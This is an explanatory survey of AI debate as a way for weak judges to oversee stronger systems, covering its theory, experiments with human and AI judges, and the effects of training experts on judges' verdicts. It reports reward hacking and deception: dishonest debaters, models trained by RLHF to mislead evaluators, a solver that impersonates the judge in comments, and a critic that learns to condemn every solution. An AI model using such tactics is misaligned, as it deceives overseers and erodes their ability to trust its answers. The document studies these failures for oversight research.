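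The theorem also doesn't cover arguments that nobody can write out in full. It assumes that the experts can predict human judgments very accurately, and it uses those judgments as the standard of truth, apart from random disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some steps. The second expert may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies procedures for the same kind of problem with only one expert.

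### Estimating instead of refuting

One of the main attractions of debate is that the experts can go straight to the part that matters, and writing out the whole argument gives that up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to keep this advantage without letting obfuscated arguments win. One expert, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find a flaw.

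The debate starts with the prover's answer and the estimator's probability that the claim under debate is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
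4. The rules work out what these imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

For example, suppose the estimator gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but the probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%. A prover who had said "too low" gains 0.4 on average. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who finally catches the estimator in a mistake can make up for earlier losses.

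In the earlier example, one of 100 steps has a hidden flaw. An honest estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average the prover gains nothing, and neither expert has to find the flaw.

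A dishonest estimator can also say the same thing about an honest argument with 100 true steps. An honest prover who picks a step and shows that it is true gains only 0.01. The earlier argument that most of 99 studies support a conclusion, because 66 of them do, is much easier to defend. An estimator who denies the conclusion has to say that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, and so must give at least one of them a probability of 74% or less. The honest prover can pick that one and gain about 0.26.

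The paper calls the second kind of argument stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For the 66 studies ρ is about 4, and for the chain of 100 necessary steps it is 100. (These examples have only one round. In a real debate you would spread so many subclaims over several rounds, because the paper's bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim in a round, which comes to about a billion for ten.)

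The guarantee has two parts. First, an honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim can do well against any estimator, however powerful. Second, an honest estimator can limit what a dishonest prover wins on average, even when the argument is unstable, without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. An unstable argument therefore tends to lose even when its conclusion is true. This is safer than letting arguments for false conclusions win, but it is bad for a patient whose case depends on one unusual measurement.

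The prover's reward for honesty shrinks as ρ and the number of rounds grow. With d rounds, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it has much to learn from. Splitting the chain of 100 necessary steps in half seven times, with ρ = 2 each time, would take on the order of 2⁷ = 128 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random.

The paper's accuracy guarantee also depends on how often its assumptions hold. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than 90% of questions correctly only if stability fails on at most about one question in 200,000. The same limit applies to failures in the prover's knowledge of the subclaims. Training might work under much weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

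An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, still gives only an average-case guarantee, so a dishonest prover might win on some questions.

### How little the judge has to read

In the earlier example from *Debate is efficient with your time*, a judge could check an argument of about a million steps by reading 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a question's Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. This measure counts only what the judge reads, so the debate itself can be very long.

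If the answer depends on a million facts, the judge needs to read at least about 20 bits. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so 20 bits can reach only about a million places, counting every possible route. With fewer bits, there would be facts the judge could never check, and the experts could mislead the judge about them. Choosing at random what to read could let the judge read at most about three fewer bits, if being wrong up to a third of the time is acceptable.

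The main theorem shows that a judge seldom needs to read much more than this minimum. If debate can settle a type of question with a polynomial-time judge, it can do so with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. As before, one expert writes down every step and the other points to a mistake, but the steps can now include the judge's own reasoning. The first expert writes out how the judge would reach a verdict on the original debate, and the judge checks only the step that the second expert disputes.

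Reading time is therefore not the main obstacle if somebody can find the right step to read. The theorem assumes all-powerful experts, who can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker experts as an open problem, along with judges whose inner workings the experts don't know and questions that depend on human values.

### What the proofs ask of the judge

The table shows how far each result deals with the four conditions that make the surgery question hard.

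| Result | Misaligned experts | Little time | Domain too complex to check | Near-expert decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate theorem | Covered, if they play perfectly | Covered, because the judge follows one line of argument | Partly covered, but the judge must be able to check the final claim | Always right, if the judge never makes a mistake |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Covered, even if the dishonest expert has unlimited computing power | Covered for long arguments, though the fixed number of judgments may be huge | Assumes that an expert can write out the whole argument in steps people can judge | As good as a person who had carefully checked every step |
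| Prover–estimator debate | Covered on average | Covered if the argument is stable | Assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim and a person can judge the last one | Nearly always right, if the assumptions almost never fail |
| Debate Query Complexity | Covered, if they are all-powerful | Covered, with about 20 bits for a million facts | Assumes steps as simple as those of a computer | Always right, if the judge never makes a mistake |

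Debate can sometimes work even when the judge doesn't understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine two experts arguing over a proof thousands of pages long. Suppose the experts agree that one object is the "left adjoint" of another, that there is only one such other object, and that left adjoints are unique. You can then conclude that there is only one object of the first kind, without knowing what the objects or left adjoints are. For the surgery question, the argument would have to end in a step that simple, but it might end in a dispute over whether a surgeon's impression of your cornea is right.

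Even a simple final step may not be enough if the judge has strong opinions. People tend to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion. In a debate, both experts might take for granted a premise that the judge rejects, and never discuss it. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, choosing people who reason well, or avoiding subjects on which people judge badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell with the idea that debate improves on a judge's own ability only once that ability is above some minimum. The theorems don't establish whether a given patient is above it.

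Debate could at least let experts admit that they don't know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an expert who successfully argues that a question is too hard to settle. For example, Alice might say that a game will last too long for anyone to show who wins within 100 moves. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If the game is still going after 100 moves, Alice's claim was right. Rewarding such claims is harder in medical advice, because an expert who can always win by saying that the evidence is uncertain will never tell you anything useful.

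A judge's errors are more dangerous than ignorance when an expert can predict them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which showed that a dishonest expert could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury of people with different backgrounds might reduce the risk. A jury takes up more people's time, and it can protect you only from errors that most of its members don't share.

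## Experiments with non-expert judges

The theorems about debate assume a judge who never makes a mistake, or whose mistakes the experts can predict. To test how well real judges do, an experimenter needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but someone else can, so that the experimenter can check the judge's answers.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI system does better than the participants but worse than human specialists. The participants do the task with the AI system's help, and the specialists mark the results. For example, patients could use a chatbot to decide who should have LASIK, and eye surgeons could check their decisions. If the patients' decisions were nearly as good as the surgeons', the method the patients used might also work on tasks that no human has mastered.

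In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well partly by answering on their own when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

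This strategy can work well. Suppose you know the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not you know the answer. If you use your own answers where you have them and the model's elsewhere, you would be right on 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72% of questions without assessing any arguments. The advantage over using the model alone disappears once the model gets right every question you can answer.

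The other common method is to create an information gap by having the experts read a text that the judge is not allowed to read, as in Ought's experiments with film reviews. This gives the experimenter a reliable ground truth and ensures that the judge starts out ignorant.

### Consultancy as the comparison

A debate between two experts might help only because the judge learns about the subject. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends an assigned answer, right or wrong. This expert can write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge gets as much material per round as in a debate.

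Consultancy is meant to resemble the worst case of training an AI system on human approval, in which the system argues convincingly for whatever answer it gives. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be correct 50% of the time.

Critics consider consultancy too easy to beat when the expert is assigned an answer to defend. A real adviser usually has the right answer more than half the time, and may argue badly for an answer they would never have chosen. In 2024 Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. Debate is then worth the trouble only if it beats OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the expert.

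### Debates about hidden stories

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported two experiments in which people debated hard reading-comprehension questions for judges without full access to the text. Both experiments included a dishonest expert. In one, each side made a single statement, and in the other the debate had two turns. Neither format brought the judges any closer to the near-expert standard.

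*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, published the following year, allowed longer exchanges. Nineteen people took part, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Earlier readers had mostly answered these questions incorrectly after 45 seconds with the story, but correctly when they had unlimited time.

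In each turn, an expert could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The judges decided when to stop and lost a small part of their score for each extra round. They saw only about 3.5% of the story in an average debate, but they chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies.

The difference between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), with 154 judgments for debate and 96 for consultancy. The sessions also took place partly at different times, because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began.

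When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges chose correctly more often in those cases (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If future systems argue for wrong answers as convincingly as the human debaters did, consultancy should become less reliable.

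*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the effect of making AI experts more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges in debates became more accurate as the experts became more persuasive, because the honest expert improved more than the dishonest one. In consultancies, more persuasive experts made judges less accurate.

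The researchers then collected 953 judgments from people who had passed a training stage. The table gives the results of both studies. The last column shows the proportion by which debate narrowed the gap between judging alone and reading the full text.

| Judges and experts | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human experts (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% | 80% |
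| Human judges, GPT-4 experts (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% | 66% |
| Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo experts (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% | up to 97% |
| AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo experts (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 62% |

The 88% is the best result with human judges in any of these experiments, and it is close to the near-expert standard. The exact share of the gap that the debates closed is uncertain because the 89% comes from a slightly harder set of questions. If people who had read the story could answer 92.5% of these questions correctly, the debates closed 86% of the gap.

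Judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their decisions. When they were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, which happened on 65% of questions, they were right 94% of the time. They gained nothing from being able to ask the experts questions during the debate.

Both studies simulated a misaligned expert and a judge who lacked time, but neither used a domain too complex to check. Anyone who could read English could have become an expert on one of these stories in about half an hour. The judges could also rely on the quotations. Without them, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, a dishonest expert could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

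In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones. For many of their tasks, in mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, the judges could see the whole problem but were less able to solve it. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the story experiments, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge model for its own answer. These tasks were closer to a domain the judge can't check, but the results showed no consistent progress toward the near-expert standard.

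### Judges who already have an opinion

People have no strong views about what happens in an unfamiliar story, but a patient may have decided years ago that laser surgery is dangerous. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) studied 68 people with firm beliefs about COVID-19, half of whom agreed with mainstream science and half of whom were skeptical of it.

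The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. They gave an answer, took part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The experts could cite research articles. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
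|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. They emphasize that debate helped mainstream judges most, because it beat consultancy by 15.2 points for them and by only 4.7 for skeptics. But that difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

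A single persuasive expert can often talk a judge out of the right answer. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate, but not by enough to be very useful. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). Someone who answered at random and always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

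This study used a specialized subject, a short time limit and an expert assigned to mislead the judge, though each question was a single claim that was either true or false. Debate closed about 19% of the gap between the judges and a specialist, assuming the specialist would always be right, but the judges still got 30% of the claims wrong.

People may also agree with an AI system without thinking very hard if they know it is usually right. A consultancy experiment can't realistically measure the harm from this habit, because the consultant is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* instead used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and participants were told that the model was right most of the time but not always.

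In the first study, 192 non-experts answered questions after talking to GPT-4. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

Some made-up numbers show how this happens. A method that makes judges more skeptical will also make them doubt right answers. Suppose that reading both sides raises judges' accuracy by 15 points on the quarter of questions that the model gets wrong, but lowers it by 5 points on the other three-quarters. The gain is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points and the loss is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points, so overall accuracy does not change.

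In the second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers through online research, and half of them received guidance from the model on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This is worrying because a patient who looks up a surgeon's advice online could also become more confident in it when it is wrong.

These studies used a real difference in knowledge and a realistic rate of error, but the model wasn't trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The methods had no overall advantage, so they did not narrow the gap. Other research suggests that this problem is common. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was more accurate than the person, adding the person usually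 reduced accuracy.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study that tested human judges without a hidden text. They analyzed 507 judgments about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as black-hole photographs and 3D-printed organs. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones.

Participants first said what they believed about the subject in general, for example whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers arranged for roughly half to start with the wrong belief. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and gave up. Two copies of Claude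 Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns each of at most 100 words, and the participants chose again.

Among the 92 people who judged debates in the main condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 people) afterwards (p = 0.028). The debate led 19 people to correct a wrong answer and 4 to abandon a right one. Among the 80 people who judged consultancies, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

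The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain than these changes suggest. Debate judges happened to start ten points lower than consultancy judges, which gave them more room to improve. Their final accuracy was only nine points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +24 points for the difference.

People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but they still did worse than chance. People with the right general belief improved from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

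Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something they could use to answer other questions. After the debate about the 1970s, for instance, they asked some participants whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Across all subjects, 58.4% answered these questions correctly. That is close to the result for the statements people had seen debated, but it isn't significantly better than chance.

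The experiment combined assigned dishonesty, very short reading time and unfamiliar subjects, and the judges could not rely on verified quotations. However, the questions were simple factual ones, and none required the judge to follow a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

If specialists would have answered every question correctly, debate closed 28% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and theirs. That figure overstates the benefit of debate, since replacing the judges' original answers with coin tosses would have produced half of the improvement. A patient who was right 57.6% of the time would fall far short of the near-expert standard.

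### When the judge is a weaker AI system

Human judges are expensive, so most plans for training AI systems with debate would use an AI judge for much of the work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps such a judge. It uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which a model must work out the rule behind colored grids.

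In this version of debate, one model proposes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is right. The experiment compared this with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

The experiments scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. For example, if 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves every answer has an accuracy of 0.70 but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

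| Expert and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

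In all five pairs, the expert was better than the judge at solving the problems, so that difference alone can't explain the results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

For instance, a critic of a computer program might give an input that makes it fail. The judge usually worked through such claims in the three pairs where debate helped, but often just summarized them in the other two. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates. With only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis, and the stronger models may have had other advantages.

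Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds made no measurable difference, although *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round helped a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened. In the human debates about stories, by contrast, judges often made the mistake of stopping early, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round. This may be because a judge who can see a program can test an objection directly, while a judge who can't see the story needs the other expert's reply.

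In the three successful pairs, the judge came within 3 points of the critic's own score, so by that measure debate nearly closed the gap between judge and expert. But the judges could see the whole problem, and neither expert had been told to defend a wrong answer. The experiment therefore tested whether debate helps a judge who is less able than the experts, but not whether the judge would do as well with a critic that was trying to deceive it.

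Carro and colleagues did use a dishonest expert, and had AI judges read the same debates as the human judges. The next table shows the accuracy of six models that received no special instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
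| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Consultancy reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Three of these judges ended above 90%, but two had started there. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the questions weren't beyond their knowledge. The near-expert result is therefore weak evidence of how much debate helps a judge who doesn't know the answer.

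The researchers created ignorance by instructing some models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at 13% and fell to 8% after debate, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are difficult to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer according to the false belief and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

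### Juries and votes

If one judge is unreliable, you could ask several. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had seen the same debate, and counted each group's votes. They formed the groups after collecting the data, so the members never met.

The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges' votes, these figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any procedure they tried with people. Most of the increase came from the debate, since weighting the votes only raised the final total from 45 correct groups to 47. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the result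 for simple voting.

You would need about 55 such judges to get a correct majority 90% of the time, and their mistakes would have to be independent. A majority of 55 people who started with the wrong general belief, and were right 44% of the time after a debate, would be right only about 20% of the time.

Discussion didn't help the human judges. Groups of two to four talked online for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Replacing the other people with two AI models that argued for opposite answers gave no significant improvement either.

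Confidence was still a useful guide before people talked. After debates about unfamiliar science, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Confident judges were right much more often in the hidden-story experiment.

Juries of AI models could be cheaper, but copies of one model tend to share its mistakes. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. When three copies had to reach a unanimous decision, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time.

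Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64% after discussion. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not have come from using different models. The researchers had told all of these judges what to believe at the start, so it is hard to know how a jury of ordinary AI judges would behave.

### Whether hidden texts can stand in for expertise

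The most encouraging results come from experiments in which the judge couldn't see a text that the experts could, and researchers disagree about how well these results apply to real expertise. Kenton and colleagues argue that a future AI system will differ from its supervisors in reasoning, creativity and many other abilities, as well as in what it has read. If the experts' only advantage is that they can look things up, debate may help mainly because each expert has a reason to find passages the other left out. Elasky and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of the weaker results from experiments in which the judge could see the text.

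Hidden texts are realistic in one respect, because part of a surgeon's advantage over you is access to information, such as the measurements of your cornea. They also let the experimenter control exactly what the judge knows. Carro and colleagues point out that every current experiment is an imperfect substitute for supervising a system more capable than any human. Choosing experts by their benchmark scores is also imperfect, because a model that does better on general tests may not know more about the question at hand.

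Their experiment with people also shows that debate can help without a hidden text or verified quotations. But the judges ended at 58%, against 88% for the best hidden-text result. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of that gap is due to the text.

The kinds of mistakes judges made are a more direct reason for caution. The 2019 physics trials ran into obfuscated arguments, which have a faulty step that nobody can find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* classed the debate as confusing in only 4% of its judges' mistakes. In 46%, the honest expert had failed to present an important piece of evidence. A better expert could fix that by quoting the right sentence, but this would not settle an obfuscated argument.

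The hidden-story results are therefore good evidence that debate can help a judge who needs facts that an expert can quote and the judge can understand. For the surgery question, these might include a published complication rate or your own test results. The experiments are much weaker evidence that debate can help when the answer depends on judgment a surgeon has developed by examining thousands of eyes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* raises the same problem for AI systems, which may know things from training that they can't support with a source the judge could check.

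## Training experts on a weak judge's verdicts

In most of the experiments with non-expert judges, the experts learned nothing from the judges. If GPT-4 failed to convince one judge, it argued the same way with the next. The closest thing to practice was the 2024 experiment that used the most persuasive of up to 16 versions of each argument.

An AI system in training may get millions of attempts, and each one can teach it a little about what the judge accepts. It may learn to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. A judge who does well with untrained experts may therefore do badly with trained ones.

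### How approval and truth come apart

In each round of training, the model answers a question several times and the judge gives a verdict on each answer. The training program turns the verdicts into rewards and makes high-reward answers more likely, so the truth of an answer affects training only if it changes the verdict.

Suppose you are judging a model's answers about eye surgery. At first, 60% of its answers are correct, and you approve 70% of those. Another 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and you approve 40% of those. The last 1% are wrong but include the claim that any eye surgeon would agree, and you approve 95% of those.

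To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by how often you approve it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers that claim surgeons would agree | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 59% |
| 5 | 90% | 7% | 71% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 76% |
| 15 | 38% | 62% | 85% |
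| 20 | 12% | 88% | 92% |

Training helps at first because the ordinary wrong answers quickly disappear. After that, the false appeal to surgeons becomes more common because you approve it more often than the truth. Your approval rate rises the whole time, so if you can't check the answers, you can't tell that you should have stopped after about five rounds.

Testing the untrained model would not have revealed the problem. You would have judged about 65% of its answers correctly and seen the trick once in 100 answers. After 20 rounds of training, you would judge only 13% correctly, although your standards had not changed.

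Some training methods have a model judge its own answers without a correct answer to compare them with. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that these methods have the same weakness, because a model's verdict on an answer it has just read does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

### The dispute over training on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model often stands in for people by predicting what they would approve. After training, the models were better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The researchers had not set out to make the models misleading, so the result suggested that ordinary training could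 have the same effect.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). In the story task, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, but the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), less than an eighth of what the model could read. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

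The reward model wasn't given any of the story. The model in training therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify the right answer. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

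The missing text may not fully explain the original reward hacking, though Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute the hacking entirely to it. In a further run, they kept the newer model and cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the change of model or the added reasoning was enough to remove the reward hacking.

They also reran only one of the three setups. They didn't retrain the version with a reward model made for the story task or repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This could have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read, but they didn't test whether fixing it would change the result.

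Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because human evaluators often can't see everything either. This is a reasonable defense of using an ignorant judge, since a patient judging a surgeon is in a similar position. But it doesn't justify using an ignorant expert, because no payment will make a surgeon right about eyes they have never examined.

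Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still agree that rewarding approval can give a model a reason to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt the experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on feedback from paid evaluators. The story result is now best read as an example of what a model learns when neither it nor the judge has the facts.

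### Training models to debate

If a model can learn to exploit a judge, a second model might learn to expose the first. Early attempts to train debaters used questions about stories hidden from the judge, and in 2023 Radhakrishnan reported no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. The first success came in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment could show whether training debaters helps the judge, but not whether it makes a model choose better answers.

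*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed its own solution to a competition mathematics problem and another copy criticized it. With a much smaller Llama model as the judge, the solutions improved more than they did in training without a critic.

The judge got worse, however, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. These results come from a single training run for each setup.

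The solutions kept improving as the judge got worse, which can happen as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's tactics lead the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still accepted four times as often as a wrong one, so training still favors being right. But if 80% of the solutions are correct, only 35% of the judge's verdicts are. A developer who only wants a better problem-solver might accept that, but a patient who has to act on the verdict could not.

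### Less hacking with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, points out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and suggests that this led Wells and colleagues to limit how long it could reason. The DeepMind team used harder problems and a stronger model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at first, but that model soon overtook it.

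The experiment compared three sources of reward. In standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate training, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The same model learned both roles. The third source was an automatic check against the correct answer, which showed roughly how much improvement was possible.

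| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and counted several attempts at the same problem as if they were independent. This makes the two-point advantage look more certain than it is.

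The results after the peak probably matter more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver started inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer, which is valuable if you have no correct answers to use in deciding when to stop training.

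The researchers suggest that hacking spreads so easily because a trick that fools the judge works on almost all problems, while mathematical skills tend to be specific to certain problems. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, models that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practiced. Models that learned from the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap between the rewards they earned on old and new problems.

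Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance later fell faster than under ordinary RLAIF.

### What the critic learns

Debate training did not make the critic honest. Some of the critic's prompts included instructions to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

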